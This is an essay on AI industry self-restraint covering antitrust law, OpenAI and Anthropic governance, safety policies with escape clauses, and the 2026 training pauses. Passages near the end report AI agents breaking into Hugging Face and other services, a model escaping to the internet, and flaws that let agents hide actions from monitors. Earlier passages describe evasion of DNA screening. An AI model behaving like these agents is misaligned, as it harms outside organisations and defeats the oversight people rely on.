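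Each company pays for its own screening, but nearly all the benefit goes to the public. Free screening software has made the first check cheap, but an expert must still review each flagged order, and the expert's time doesn't get cheaper when DNA does. A customer who dislikes the delay can buy from a company outside the consortium or, in some cases, make short pieces of DNA with a laboratory machine.

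In a test that Rey Edison, Shay Toner and Kevin Esvelt reported in 2024, researchers ordered disguised fragments of the 1918 influenza virus from 38 companies, with the FBI's knowledge. Thirty-six shipped them. The fragments were harmless by themselves, and a company could reasonably say that its customer was a genuine researcher. But the test showed that a buyer could easily get past screening with simple tricks, including spreading the orders among many sellers. A company can't detect that trick unless sellers compare orders.

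Cooperation worked better when the problem was technical. In 2025 Microsoft researchers reported that AI tools could redesign toxic proteins so that screening software missed many of them. The software's makers helped develop a fix that raised average detection to 97 per cent for the designs most likely to work.

Governments have been slow to require screening. At the end of 2025 no federal statute required American DNA companies to screen. The government had planned to require federally funded researchers to buy only from companies that did, but in May 2025 President Trump ordered officials to revise or replace that policy within 90 days, and they missed the deadline. In December the European Commission proposed a law that would make screening compulsory in the European Union. Compulsory screening would help the companies that already screen, because their rivals would have to pay for it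 too.

### When competition law forbids an agreement

The payoff table could also describe two companies that both want to charge high prices, where each would gain by undercutting the other. Askell and colleagues point out that a price war is a collective action problem for companies but usually good for everybody else. Competition (antitrust) law is meant to stop companies from solving problems of this kind.

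American courts judge most agreements between competitors by weighing their benefits against their harms, but they normally condemn an agreement to restrict output without considering its benefits. *Enabling Frontier Lab Collaboration to Mitigate AI Safety Risks* (Felstead, 2025) applies these rules to a proposal by Jide Alaga and Jonas Schuett, in which AI companies would stop work on similar models whenever one company's model failed a test for dangerous abilities. The legal risk depends on how the companies arrange to stop.

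| Arrangement | What the companies do | Legal risk |
|---|---|---|
| Voluntary pause | Each decides alone, under public pressure | Low |
| Shared auditor | Each signs a separate contract with the same auditor, whose findings can halt them all | Uncertain |
| Pausing agreement | They sign a contract to test, notify one another and stop | High |
| Legal requirement | They obey a law that orders them to stop | None under antitrust law |

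The arrangements that are legally safest for companies to make by themselves are also the least likely to work. In his 2026 article, Felstead notes that commitments, verification and consequences for cheating make a pause effective, but they also help a plaintiff prove that an illegal agreement exists. Safety might not be a valid defense, either. In 1978 the Supreme Court rejected an engineers' association's argument that competitive bidding would endanger the public. Felstead thinks a court might be more sympathetic to AI companies, because the possible harm is catastrophic and would fall mostly on outsiders, but companies can't count on that.

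Coordinated restraint can lead to a lawsuit. In September 2026, after the heads of OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google DeepMind had publicly agreed with Amodei's call to slow down, subscribers sued those three companies and Anthropic. *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement* (Huamani, 2026) reports that the plaintiffs object to what they call collective restraint, which they say would reduce the value of their subscriptions, but not to any company slowing down by itself.

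Officials reply that companies don't need an antitrust exemption to work together on safety. According to Mondaq's *AI Safety Collaboration And Antitrust*, the current head of the Justice Department's antitrust division and a predecessor both think existing law allows legitimate cooperation. In a 2014 statement, the government took a similar view of companies that share technical information about cyber threats. OpenAI's chief lobbyist, Chris Lehane, also saw no need for a waiver to discuss safety with Anthropic and Google, according to The Indian Express' *US FTC chair suspicious of calls for AI antitrust exemptions*.

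This is a good answer for companies that want to exchange test results or warn one another about attacks, but the 2014 statement did not cover agreements about how fast to develop products, such as a joint slowdown. A separate law protects joint research from being automatically ruled illegal, but Felstead notes in his 2025 paper that this protection excludes restrictions on output. He proposes a narrow exception for safety pauses that are temporary, transparent and open to review.

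Companies can also ask the Justice Department whether it would challenge a plan. A favourable reply would not bind the department forever or prevent private lawsuits. Felstead found no legal barrier to asking, but wrote in 2025 that AI companies had apparently not done so. A company that blames competition law for its failure to coordinate should at least have submitted a specific plan to the department.

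There are good reasons to keep any antitrust exception narrow. European regulators fined carmakers about $1 billion for agreeing not to clean their exhaust gases more thoroughly than the law required, according to Clubic's *Les géants de l’IA veulent ralentir*. The companies had started by cooperating on technology to reduce emissions. Most of the antitrust experts consulted for the U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *AI & Antitrust* (2026) opposed a formal exemption, though many wanted government guidance. The Chamber is a business lobby and did not name the experts, but their worry about industries using safety as a cover for limiting competition fits the carmakers' case.

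### When incumbents write the rules

A company that asks the government for a law avoids the antitrust problem but invites suspicion of regulatory capture, in which an industry shapes regulation to serve itself. Large companies can often afford to comply with rules that would ruin a small competitor. Andrew Ferguson, who chairs the Federal Trade Commission, said that "everyone should be deeply suspicious" of companies that ask for both regulation and an antitrust exemption. Aidan Gomez, a founder of the smaller AI company Cohere, objected that a few commercially aligned companies should not write the rules for such an important technology.

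In October 2025 David Sacks, then the White House's adviser on AI, accused Anthropic of using fear to capture regulators. The journalist Albergotti (2025), in *White House feud with Anthropic reveals broader AI safety concerns*, thought the company's leaders were sincere. He was probably right, but that doesn't answer the charge, because a founder who sincerely believes his company is the safest may also sincerely support a rule that keeps everyone else out.

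A rule isn't bad just because some of its supporters stand to gain from it. The economist Bruce Yandle observed in 1983 that Baptists had supported bans on Sunday alcohol sales on moral grounds, while bootleggers had supported them because they were good for business. Environmentalists and DuPont similarly both supported limits on CFCs under the Montreal Protocol. DuPont hoped to profit, but the treaty still protected the ozone layer.

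Which companies a rule would hurt depends on its design. An expensive licence for every AI developer would hurt newcomers most. A pause that applied only to the most capable models would hurt the leading companies most, because they would have to stop while the others caught up. Anthropic has warned that a slowdown could leave everyone less safe if the least cautious developers catch up. This is a reasonable safety concern, but a company that wanted to protect its lead would say the same thing. Anthropic can't settle the matter by explaining its motives, so a legislature should hear from smaller companies and independent experts before deciding whom a pause would cover.

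Lawmakers can reduce the advantage a rule gives incumbents by making compliance cheap or by placing the heaviest duties on the largest companies. Free software lets a small DNA company run the first safety check on its orders at little cost. California's 2025 law on frontier AI reserves its strictest requirements for developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue. Exempting small companies is risky if one of them can build something as dangerous as a large company can, so a developer should lose the exemption once its models become dangerous enough, whatever its revenue.

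## Whether a company can bind itself to its promises

Until legislators write such rules, people outside an AI company depend largely on what it has promised. By the time a promise of restraint applies, the company may have far more to gain from breaking it than when it made the promise. A commitment is binding if breaking it would seriously hurt the company and someone other than the company can enforce it.

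The gas company could commit itself to a better seal in several ways. Its chief executive could promise one in a speech. The company could publish a policy requiring the seal, although the managers who wrote it could later change it. It could change its governance, perhaps by letting the neighbours choose some of its directors. It could also bind itself legally by signing a contract that lets the neighbours sue if it leaves the seal out.

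Even a contract deters cheating only while the expected penalty exceeds the saving. Suppose the company saves $1 million a year by leaving out the seal and would owe the neighbours $3 million if they proved it had done so. If they have an even chance of proving it, the company would pay $1.5 million on average, so it does better to keep its word. But if a price war raises the saving to $2 million, the company gains by cheating despite the contract.

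### OpenAI's charter and its board

OpenAI's 2018 charter promised that if a "value-aligned, safety-conscious project" came close to building AGI first, OpenAI would stop competing with it and start helping it. A typical trigger might be a better-than-even chance of success within two years. The company worried that a race in the late stages of AGI development would leave no time for safety precautions. TIME's *How Anthropic Designed Itself to Avoid OpenAI's Mistakes* reports that Amodei wrote most of the charter while he worked at OpenAI. He later helped found Anthropic, a competitor that describes itself in much the same terms.

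OpenAI doesn't appear to have ever invoked the promise. An outsider would struggle to show that OpenAI had broken it, because OpenAI decides whether a rival shares its values, cares enough about safety and is close enough to AGI. A rival that met every condition would still have no right to demand help.

OpenAI began as a nonprofit, and in 2019 it set up a company that could take investors' money. It capped the first investors' returns at 100 times what they put in. Anything above that would go to the nonprofit, whose board controlled the company. The directors had no duty to increase profits for shareholders.

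In November 2023 OpenAI's board fired Altman, saying that he had not been consistently candid with it. More than 700 of the roughly 770 employees, many of whom held valuable shares, threatened to leave for Microsoft, the company's main investor. Altman returned after five days, and two of the directors who had dismissed him resigned. The board had the legal power to remove him, but persisting would have left the company with hardly any staff.

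A law firm that later reviewed the episode found that the directors dismissed Altman because they had lost trust in him, not because of concerns about safety or the pace of development. The crisis therefore didn't test whether the board could stop a dangerous model, but it suggests that doing so would have been difficult. Employees who would leave over the dismissal of a popular chief executive might also leave if the board cancelled a product that made their shares valuable.

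In December 2024 OpenAI proposed a restructuring that would have ended its nonprofit's control of the company. Investors had given it strong reasons to restructure. SoftBank, for example, could cut its promised investment by billions of dollars if OpenAI did not restructure by the end of 2025. But the attorneys general of California and Delaware can go to court to protect a charity's assets, and after talks with them OpenAI announced that the nonprofit would stay in control.

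When OpenAI completed its restructuring in October 2025, the nonprofit kept the power to appoint and replace the company's directors and owned about 26 per cent of the shares. The restructuring removed the cap on investors' returns. Delaware's attorney general obtained a condition that directors must consider only the mission, not shareholders' financial interests, when deciding questions of safety and security.

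The nonprofit kept control partly because officials outside the company could sue. Nobody in a comparable position defended the cap once investors wanted it gone. It is too early to say how well the condition on safety decisions will work. An attorney general can enforce it only after learning how the directors reached a decision, and nearly the same people sat on both boards when the new structure began.

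### What Anthropic's trust can do

Anthropic is a public benefit corporation, so its directors must consider more than profit. Its *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), which it filed before selling shares to the public, says that the directors must balance shareholders' financial interests, the interests of people affected by the company's conduct, and the company's purpose of developing advanced AI responsibly "for the long-term benefit of humanity".

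Only shareholders can sue to enforce this duty. While Anthropic was private, those suing needed to hold at least 2 per cent of its shares between them. Delaware law requires less for a listed company, where $2 million worth of shares is enough. But courts will generally accept any informed decision that a sensible person could have made, if the directors had no personal stake in it. The duty therefore lets directors put safety ahead of profit but will seldom force them to.

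Anthropic added a second device, the Long-Term Benefit Trust. Anthropic's *The Long-Term Benefit Trust* describes five trustees whom the company has tried to insulate from any financial interest in it. The trust holds a special class of shares that carries no right to profits but lets it choose directors. The trust would originally have elected one of five directors, then two, and eventually three, according to the Harvard Law School Forum on Corporate Governance's *Anthropic Long-Term Benefit Trust* (2023).

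The trust was slow to use its power. By October 2026 it could fill four of the board's seven seats, but one of the four had been empty since a director resigned in May, according to the pseudonymous writer loops (2026) in *Anthropic's corporate structure*. That left three directors chosen by the trust and three chosen by shareholders, and Amodei, as chief executive, could break a tie unless he had a conflict of interest. The trust's directors therefore could not outvote the others on most matters for several months.

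Under the rules for the listed company, the trust can elect and remove a majority of the board. It can't dismiss the chief executive itself, as NDTV Profit's *Can An AI Trust Fire The CEO?* points out, though a board majority it chose could. It also has no vote on most other shareholder matters. On those, a single share belonging to the seven founders carries 50.1 per cent of the votes. The founders decide by majority how to cast those votes, according to The Straits Times' *Anthropic leaders to control AI lab via ‘Founder LLC’*, so four of them can outvote every other shareholder.

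#### The critics' case

The blogger thezvi concludes from the filing, in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, that the founders and employees together can overrule the trust. Employees other than the founders will receive special voting shares, almost entirely in proportion to the shares they have pledged to charity. This is better than giving the most votes to those with the most money at stake. However, employees who saw the trust as a threat to the company might side with the founders, much as OpenAI's staff sided with Altman.

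Outsiders have also found it hard to learn what the trust's powers are. In 2023 Anthropic disclosed that a large enough majority of shareholders could change the trust without the trustees' consent, but it didn't say how large. Three years later, loops found no such mechanism in the company's certificate of incorporation and assumed it was in the agreement governing the trust, which Anthropic had not published. The company and some large, long-standing shareholders can enforce that agreement, but the public can't.

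Thezvi also complains that the trustees make "a good governance body, not an AI safety body". Paul Christiano, who founded the Alignment Research Center, an AI safety nonprofit, was an early member of the trust but left in 2024. The current chair, Neil "Buddy" Shah, comes from global health. When Mariano-Florentino Cuéllar joined, Anthropic emphasised his background in law, governance and international affairs. Trustees like these may be very good at spotting a badly run company. It is less clear that they would know when to distrust the company's researchers about a new model, although they could ask outside experts.

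#### The company's reply

Anthropic's filing describes the founders as "distinctly equipped to be stewards of our mission". They have worked together for years, and an investor who wants faster growth can't vote them out. A trust that could easily remove the founders might also do harm, for example if its members were naive or under pressure from a government.

This is a reasonable defence against outside investors, but a commitment is also supposed to restrain the people who made it. If the founders themselves decided to cut corners to keep up with OpenAI, their votes would make them harder to stop.

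In 2023 investors and customers asked Anthropic's general counsel, Brian Israel, whether the company could have a crisis like OpenAI's, and he said it couldn't. Gillian Hadfield, a law professor who had talked to Anthropic while it was designing the trust, thought it could, according to TheWrap's *After OpenAI’s Chaos, Anthropic Has An Opportunity*. Israel's answer was comforting to investors. But the trust can stop a dangerous model only if its directors can defy the chief executive and withstand the reaction, so anyone counting on it to do that should hope Hadfield was right.

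The trust will become more important when most of the founders have gone and their special share has lapsed. From then on, according to KSL's *Who controls powerful AI?*, directors will serve staggered three-year terms, which makes a hostile takeover harder. Even if someone with no interest in the mission acquired the trust's own share, provisions on the company's public benefit purpose would still apply to the directors. These protections may come too late, because if AI advances as fast as Anthropic expects, the company will make many of its most dangerous decisions while the founders are still in charge.

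#### What the listing changed

Anthropic listed its shares on 19 November 2026. The company was worth $2 trillion at its peak that day and about $1.3 trillion by the end of the month, according to Scripps News. Public shareholders can't outvote the founders, but they can sell their shares. A falling share price would make it more expensive for the company to raise money and reduce the value of employees' shares.

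Anthropic warned investors that it might delay or abandon opportunities for its mission. The warning makes restraint legally safer, because people who bought shares after reading it can hardly claim that the company hid the possibility. Thezvi thinks Anthropic still understated in the filing how much it would sacrifice for safety. Eleven days after the listing, Anthropic announced a six-week delay in training its next model, so going public had not ruled out a short, costly pause.

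Anthropic's contracts may be a greater obstacle to a long pause in training. A *Wall Street Journal* report that thezvi quotes puts the company's cloud computing commitments at about $450 billion over the next seven to ten years, or roughly $45 billion to $64 billion a year, and it can't cancel most of them. Anthropic had about $131 billion in cash and short-term investments in June, and it could keep selling its existing models during a pause. But a cloud supplier can sue Anthropic over an unpaid bill, while most of the people a new model might endanger have no contract with the company to enforce.

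### Safety policies with exits

Anthropic's first Responsible Scaling Policy, published in September 2023, tied the development of more capable models to stricter safeguards. According to *The Trillion-Dollar Pause*, it "implicitly requires us to temporarily pause training" if the models advanced faster than the safeguards. The essay also reports that, on more than a dozen occasions, employees told a longtime critic that the policy "binds them to a mast". They were comparing the company to Ulysses, who had his crew tie him to the mast so he could hear the sirens without steering towards them.

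A promise binds a company only if someone else can hold the company to it after it changes its mind. Anthropic's board could change the company's Responsible Scaling Policy after consulting the Long-Term Benefit Trust, and nobody outside the company could require it to keep the old version. Nor could outsiders hold Google to its pledge not to develop AI for weapons.

The policy did influence Anthropic's behaviour. When the company released Claude Opus 4 in May 2025, it introduced stricter security and stronger safeguards against weapons misuse because it could no longer rule out that the model needed them. But shortly before the release, it had narrowed the security standard so that it no longer covered theft of the model by sophisticated insiders.

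Version 3 of the policy took effect on 24 February 2026 and dropped the earlier pledge to pause if safeguards were inadequate. Semafor reported that Anthropic would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over its competitors. The company instead promised to publish safety goals and regular reports on the risks of its models.

Anthropic argued that if careful developers stopped while others went ahead, the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace, and the careful ones would lose the ability to do useful safety research. It also said governments had acted more slowly than it had hoped. Jared Kaplan, one of the founders, said Anthropic wouldn't help anyone by stopping training models while competitors were "blazing ahead".

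These are serious reasons, and they follow from the break-even calculation for a careful newcomer. If Anthropic's absence would make the outcome worse, a pledge that forces it to drop out could do harm. But Anthropic could have made the same argument in 2023. OpenAI had released GPT-4 six months before Anthropic published its first policy, and nobody could have been confident that rivals would wait. Anthropic either gave too little thought to what it would do if they didn't, or wrongly expected governments and other companies to follow its example.

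By the time Anthropic dropped the pledge, it also had much more to lose by keeping it. The company was worth about $4 billion when it published the first policy and about $380 billion in February 2026. Money may not have been the motive, since in the same week Anthropic refused to give up its two limits on military use despite the Pentagon's threat to punish it. But a pause would have cost far more than the company could have expected in 2023, and nothing in the policy made breaking it more expensive as the company grew.

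A strict pledge also puts the people running the tests under pressure not to find a danger if finding one would automatically halt a project worth billions of dollars. Reports that trigger no automatic halt may be more candid, but a company can publish a candid report about a serious danger and then carry on as before.

#### OpenAI's adjustment clause

OpenAI's Preparedness Framework sets out how the company tests its models for severe dangers and what safeguards they need. In the April 2025 version, OpenAI said it might adjust its requirements if another developer released a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. It promised to first confirm that the risks had changed and acknowledge the adjustment publicly. It also said the change must not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm, and that its safeguards would remain more protective than the other developer's.

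The clause makes most sense when the danger is misuse. If a rival's chatbot already gives criminals detailed help with hacking, OpenAI protects fewer people by blocking the same requests. The clause makes much less sense when the danger is losing control of the AI itself, because a second poorly controlled system adds to the risk from the first, and the rival's recklessness is then a reason for OpenAI to take more care.

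The safeguards could also weaken in stages. Suppose OpenAI's safeguards block 95 per cent of dangerous requests and a reckless rival releases a model that blocks only 60 per cent. OpenAI could drop to 70 per cent and still be more protective than the rival. A third company with a similar clause could then cite both to justify weakening its own safeguards. The requirement not to increase overall risk is meant to prevent this, but OpenAI itself judges whether it has met that requirement.

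### Axon's ethics board

Axon, which makes Tasers and most of the body cameras used by American police, tried to restrain itself by setting up an outside board of advisers in 2018 to examine its use of AI. In 2019 the board advised against putting face recognition on body cameras, because the technology wasn't reliable enough and made more mistakes with some groups of people than with others. Axon agreed not to sell such a product for the time being.

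In May 2022 a gunman killed 19 children and two teachers at a school in Uvalde, Texas. Nine days later Axon's chief executive, Rick Smith, announced plans for a Taser-armed drone meant to stop school shooters. Axon's AI ethics board had recently voted 8–4 against even a limited police trial of Taser drones, and the company had not consulted it about putting them in schools. Nine board members resigned, and Axon paused the project as the dispute became public.

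The board could not block a product, so its members' only real sanction was to resign and explain why, which they could do only once. Axon replaced the board with an advisory council that also had no veto.

In December 2025 police in Edmonton, Canada, began testing Axon body cameras that compared people's faces with a watch list of about 7,000 names. Smith called the trial early field research and said the technology had become more accurate since 2019. He may have been right about the accuracy, but Barry Friedman, who had chaired the old board, objected that Axon was going ahead without enough public debate or independent testing.

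Competition is hard to blame for this decision. According to the Associated Press, Axon's main rival, Motorola Solutions, said it could add face recognition to its cameras but had chosen not to use it to identify people in this way. A promise to hold back for as long as Motorola did might therefore have restrained Axon more than its 2019 promise, which let the company decide when the technology was ready.

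### What a promise with an exit is worth

A promise with an exception for competition can still rule out other excuses and give critics something specific to check. Anthropic's current policy would make it hard for the company to justify rushing out a dangerous model just to please shareholders while it was well ahead of its competitors. OpenAI's clause, if OpenAI follows it, would require the company to make a public admission before weakening its safeguards.

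Such a promise offers very little protection against a race, though. When several companies are within a few months of one another, none has a significant lead, so each can go ahead. This is also when they are most likely to cut corners. A conditional pledge that rivals could verify and enforce would offer more protection. Anthropic's release from its promise depends on its position in the race, and it applies even if every rival would have been willing to stop.

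Being honest about the escape clause has some value, because a recruit who reads the 2026 policy knows that Anthropic may keep going without the safeguards it would like. But anyone who joined in 2023 because the company had bound itself had a reasonable complaint when it dropped that commitment, and so did anyone who had opposed stricter laws on the grounds that AI companies were already bound. Anthropic explained the change publicly, which is better than quietly ignoring the old policy, but for more than two years it had received credit for a stronger promise than it was willing to keep.

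California has turned part of this into a legal duty. Since January 2026, its law on frontier AI has required the largest developers to publish a safety framework and follow it, and the state's attorney general can sue those that don't. The companies still write the frameworks, and they can change them if they publish their reasons within 30 days. The maximum fine is $1 million per violation. Anthropic's revenue in the third quarter of 2026 was $16.8 billion, or about $1 million every eight minutes.

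## Whether rivals follow a careful AI company

Losing recruits and customers to a more careful rival might make a large AI company more careful, though a $1 million fine is unlikely to. Anthropic depends heavily on this possibility because other companies will probably build many of the most dangerous AI systems. Much of the good that Anthropic hopes to do would therefore come from changing how those companies build them.

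### How the race to the top should work

Anthropic hopes for what it calls a race to the top. A company adopts a practice that makes its AI safer, and job candidates, customers or journalists reward it. Its rivals then copy the practice so that they don't lose out.

Amodei says he has seen this happen in recruiting. When candidates join Anthropic because of a responsible practice X, he asks them, "please tell the companies you turned down that you chose Anthropic because of X". Once a few have done so, he writes, other companies almost always become much more interested in X. He also hopes to help in ways that don't depend on rewards, by publishing safety techniques that rivals can use and risk reports that the public can use to watch the industry more closely.

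Amodei hears why candidates chose Anthropic, but he has to guess why another company changed its policy. A company may also become interested in a practice without adopting it. The blogger thezvi mostly likes the mechanism, but worries that candidates who want to seem a good fit for Anthropic may praise a safety practice whatever their real reasons for choosing the company. That would give other companies a false idea of what recruits want.

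Rewards like these should work much better for cheap practices than for expensive ones. Suppose a company loses ten researchers a year to a competitor that lets outsiders test its models. If each researcher is worth $5 million to the company and outside testing costs $20 million, the company gains $30 million by copying its competitor. But if the practice is a six-week delay that costs $1 billion, the company would have to attract 200 more researchers to break even. Rivals also have a reason not to copy a delay, because they can win customers while the careful company waits.

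Published research is the easiest thing for rivals to copy. In May 2024 Anthropic used a technique called a sparse autoencoder to identify millions of concepts inside one of its commercial models, which helps researchers see what the model is representing as it works. OpenAI published similar work on GPT-4 the next month, and Google DeepMind released a large set of such tools for its own models in July. Anthropic's early results, published in October 2023, probably encouraged the others. However, an independent group had described a closely related method in September 2023, so other companies might have taken it up without Anthropic.

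### The spread of safety policies

Anthropic's supporters often point to safety policies like its Responsible Scaling Policy, the first of its kind, published in September 2023. The idea came partly from ARC Evals (now METR), a nonprofit that tests AI models.

| Company | First policy | What governments were doing |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | September 2023 | Britain was preparing a summit on AI safety |
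| OpenAI | December 2023 | The summit had taken place in early November |
| Google DeepMind | May 2024 | A second summit, in Seoul, began four days later |
| Meta, Microsoft, Amazon and xAI | February 2025 | The deadline that companies had accepted in Seoul arrived |

OpenAI is the company most likely to have copied Anthropic. Its policy came three months after Anthropic's and had the same basic structure, with levels of danger, tests for each level and safeguards that depended on the results. But in October, only about five weeks after Anthropic published its policy, OpenAI said it was already working on one of this kind. It was replying to the British government, which had asked the leading companies, ahead of its November summit, to describe their safety practices.

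Government pressure explains the later policies better than competition for recruits does. In Seoul, 16 companies promised to publish policies before the next summit, in Paris in February 2025. Meta, Microsoft, Amazon and xAI published theirs within about ten days of the Paris summit. If they had mainly wanted to compete with Anthropic for recruits, they would have had no reason to wait 17 months and then act at the same time. By METR's count, 12 companies had published policies by the end of 2025. Several that had made the promise missed the deadline.

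Anthropic still deserves some credit, because the Seoul promise followed the approach it had worked out with ARC Evals. Governments could ask for such policies more easily once a company had shown that it could publish one and stay in business. Most likely, Anthropic influenced what the policies contained, and governments got most of the other companies to write them.

Rivals copied the general structure more closely than the content. Meta's first policy covered cyberattacks and chemical and biological weapons but not loss of control over AI. xAI published a draft policy that applied only to future models. The company said it would finish the policy within three months but took six, and it released Grok 4 in the meantime.

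Companies also adopted similar exceptions. By October 2024, Anthropic's policy included a note that the company might lower its safeguards if another developer went ahead without equivalent ones. OpenAI added a similar clause in April 2025. It may have reached the idea independently, since every company in a race has a reason to want such a clause, but rivals can copy a careful company's exceptions as well as its safeguards.

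Better evidence of influence comes from 2025, when the policies began to affect products. Two months after Anthropic tightened its safeguards for Claude Opus 4 as a precaution, OpenAI took a similar precaution against biological weapons when it released ChatGPT Agent, also without definite proof of danger. Both companies' models were reaching similar abilities, so OpenAI might have acted anyway. Still, OpenAI did more than publish a document, because its safeguards made the product more expensive to run and sometimes blocked legitimate biologists.

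#### Whether companies kept their promises

In *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?*, Jennifer Wang, Kayla Huang, Kevin Klyman and Rishi Bommasani (2025) checked whether sixteen companies had kept eight earlier commitments to the Biden administration, including testing their models for dangers, protecting them from theft and publishing reports on what they could do. They graded each company on what it had publicly disclosed, using a detailed scoring guide for each commitment.

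OpenAI had the highest score, at 83 per cent, but the average was 53 per cent. The seven companies that signed in July 2023, including OpenAI, Google and Anthropic, averaged 69 per cent. Eight more signed that September and averaged 45 per cent, and Apple, which joined a year after the first group, scored 13 per cent. Companies did worst on protecting their models from theft, where the average was 17 per cent and 11 companies scored zero.

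These scores understate what companies did in private. A company might have excellent security and say little about it because a detailed description could help a thief. Some of the later signatories, such as Adobe and Palantir, also weren't training frontier models and may have considered parts of the promise irrelevant. But in a race to the top, candidates, customers and journalists reward careful companies, and they can't reward security measures they never hear about. The low scores therefore suggest that these groups had little information to act on, even if the companies were more careful than they appeared.

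### The chatbot that Anthropic held back

Before Anthropic published any policy, it tried a more expensive kind of restraint by not releasing the first version of Claude. It trained the model in the spring of 2022 and used it for safety research. Amodei later explained that he had worried a release would set off a race.

OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022. Karen Hao and Charlie Warzel reported in *The Atlantic* in 2023 that OpenAI's leaders had heard Anthropic was developing a chatbot and hurried to release theirs first. Google had also been holding back a chatbot, partly because it worried about harmful or false answers, but announced a public version about ten weeks after ChatGPT appeared. Anthropic released Claude in March 2023, on the same day OpenAI released GPT-4.

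This is poor evidence for a race to the top. Anthropic had not told the public that it was holding Claude back, so nobody could reward it for doing so, and the rumour that reached OpenAI was about a competing product. Because Anthropic had already developed the model, OpenAI's leaders had good reason to think it could release a product at any time. A company that builds a powerful system without selling it can put almost as much pressure on its rivals as one that sells it.

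The delay may have done some good without anyone copying it. If Anthropic had released Claude in the summer of 2022, the public race to build chatbots might have begun several months earlier. By waiting, Anthropic gave up the chance to be the first company most people associated with chatbots. That was probably a large sacrifice, although nobody knew at the time how popular chatbots would become.

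### The pauses of 2026

KTVU's *Anthropic CEO announces delay in training company's latest AI model* lists disclosures by OpenAI and Anthropic in July 2026, Meta in August and Google in September that their models had attacked outside organisations during tests. These incidents gave every company a reason to slow down whether or not Anthropic did. Evidence that a company copied Anthropic would therefore need to show that it acted after Anthropic did, and preferably that it adopted some detail the incidents alone would not explain.

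OpenAI's first pause doesn't fit that description. Fortune's *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks* (2026) reported on 18 August that the company had stopped some training after its agents broke into Hugging Face and four other services. Its largest planned runs of reinforcement learning, in which a model learns from rewards for good results, were still on hold. OpenAI said stricter security had brought "great cost and delays to frontier research". Amodei published *We Must Pace the Frontier* almost four weeks after Fortune's report.

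Exame's *Cientista-chefe da OpenAI propõe limite até IA ser mais segura* (2026) reports that OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, called for caution before Amodei did. On 6 September, Pachocki published an essay favouring voluntary slowdowns until AI companies agreed on safety standards. Amodei linked to it in his own essay six days later, as evidence that AI was beginning to help build its successors at other companies. The influence may therefore have gone from OpenAI to Anthropic.

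#### Amodei's September essay

Amodei gave two reasons for slowing down. The first was that AI had been improving much faster since about the summer because it was helping to develop the next generation of models. The second was that a swarm of agents as badly behaved as those that attacked Hugging Face, but more capable, might be able to take over the entire internet within six to 12 months. He had seen little point in a pause in 2023 because models were then too weak for researchers to learn much about the dangers of later ones. He argued that by 2026 an extra year or two of research could greatly reduce the risk.

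He proposed that every frontier AI company give outside evaluators, such as METR, lasting access similar to an employee's. They would check whether the company kept its safety promises, report incidents and examine how it trained its models. The idea resembles bank supervision, in which officials sometimes work inside the banks they oversee. Anthropic immediately committed to giving evaluators this access. The rest of his plan, which called for agreement among companies in democracies and talks with authoritarian states, would need other people's cooperation.

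Altman promised that OpenAI would admit evaluators on the same terms, Outlook India reported. This is the clearest case of copying in 2026, because it happened within days and repeated a specific proposal. OpenAI had already let METR investigate the Hugging Face attack, which made the promise a smaller step. According to Alberto's *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test*, Elon Musk and Demis Hassabis also supported the essay. Musk's public reply was only three words long and named no policy.

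*OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (The Straits Times, 2026) reports that METR and another nonprofit, Redwood Research, found several weaknesses in OpenAI's internal systems during a pilot review. One weakness could have let agents hide hundreds of their actions from the company's monitors. OpenAI said that it had fixed all the weaknesses affecting its production safeguards, but the evaluators had not verified the fixes. Thezvi reports that neither Anthropic nor OpenAI has given outsiders the same access as employees, partly because both want to protect their trade secrets. If he is right, OpenAI copied both Anthropic's promise and its limits on outsiders' access.

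#### OpenAI's September pause

OpenAI stopped training its most capable models for a second time after a research model exploited a configuration error to reach the internet. It resumed training on 1 October after an 11-day pause, according to The Tribune's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI model training after 11-day pause over security concerns*. During the pause, OpenAI had teams of agents try to escape from its research systems, and it repaired the previously unknown flaws they found.

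On 28 September OpenAI also halted the release of GPT-6.1 Astra because its researchers had raised concerns about unauthorised behaviour. It lost a product and some time but continued to compete, releasing another model, GPT-6.2, by late November.

Both decisions came after Amodei's essay, but they also had immediate causes inside OpenAI. The essay may have made them easier. A manager who wants to stop a training run has a better argument if the company's main competitor has just called for slowing down, because that competitor is less likely to take full advantage of the pause. OpenAI's internal discussions are not public, so this is a guess.

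*OpenAI's 2026 IPO Delay* (Curry, 2026) reports that OpenAI also decided against listing its shares in 2026, citing safety concerns. Anthropic did not follow and went public in November. OpenAI may have had other reasons to wait, since it was losing far more money than Anthropic.

### What Google did

Google kept releasing models rapidly. It announced Gemini 4 Neon on 18 November (LSDI, *Gemini 4 Neon, Google annuncia il nuovo modello*, 2026). Neon was the fourth Gemini 4 model in roughly seven weeks and replaced one that Google had introduced at the start of October, according to The Free Press Journal's *Google Launches Gemini 4 Neon Mid-Tier AI Model*. Google promoted Neon's speed and said the model ranked third on a widely used index of model performance.

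Neon can't have been a response to Anthropic's delay, because Anthropic announced the delay 12 days later. Neon is more relevant to the September essay, which Hassabis had supported two months earlier. His support doesn't appear to have slowed Google's product launches.

But the number of launches is a rough measure of how fast a company's AI is improving. A company can make several products from the same underlying model, and Artificial Analysis, which compiles the index, called Neon a small improvement over a slightly older Google model. Google also at first limited a cybersecurity version of Neon to trusted defenders. It seems to have been more willing to control who used its models than to release fewer of them, which fits the view that companies copy the forms of caution that require less sacrifice.

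### Anthropic's delay

On 30 November Amodei announced that Anthropic would postpone training its next frontier model from November to January, a delay of at least six weeks. Mathur reports in *Anthropic pushes next AI model to January* that Anthropic was moving more than 100 additional employees to safety projects and had fixed over 18,000 security issues in its internal systems. Amodei said that no incident had prompted the decision. If so, the delay is a better example of voluntary restraint than OpenAI's pauses, which followed specific failures.

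Anthropic also promised to experiment with a 14-day wait after training each model that is more capable than earlier ones. During the wait, the company won't use the model for research on making AI more capable, but may use it for safety and security work. This would slow the cycle in which each model helps build the next.

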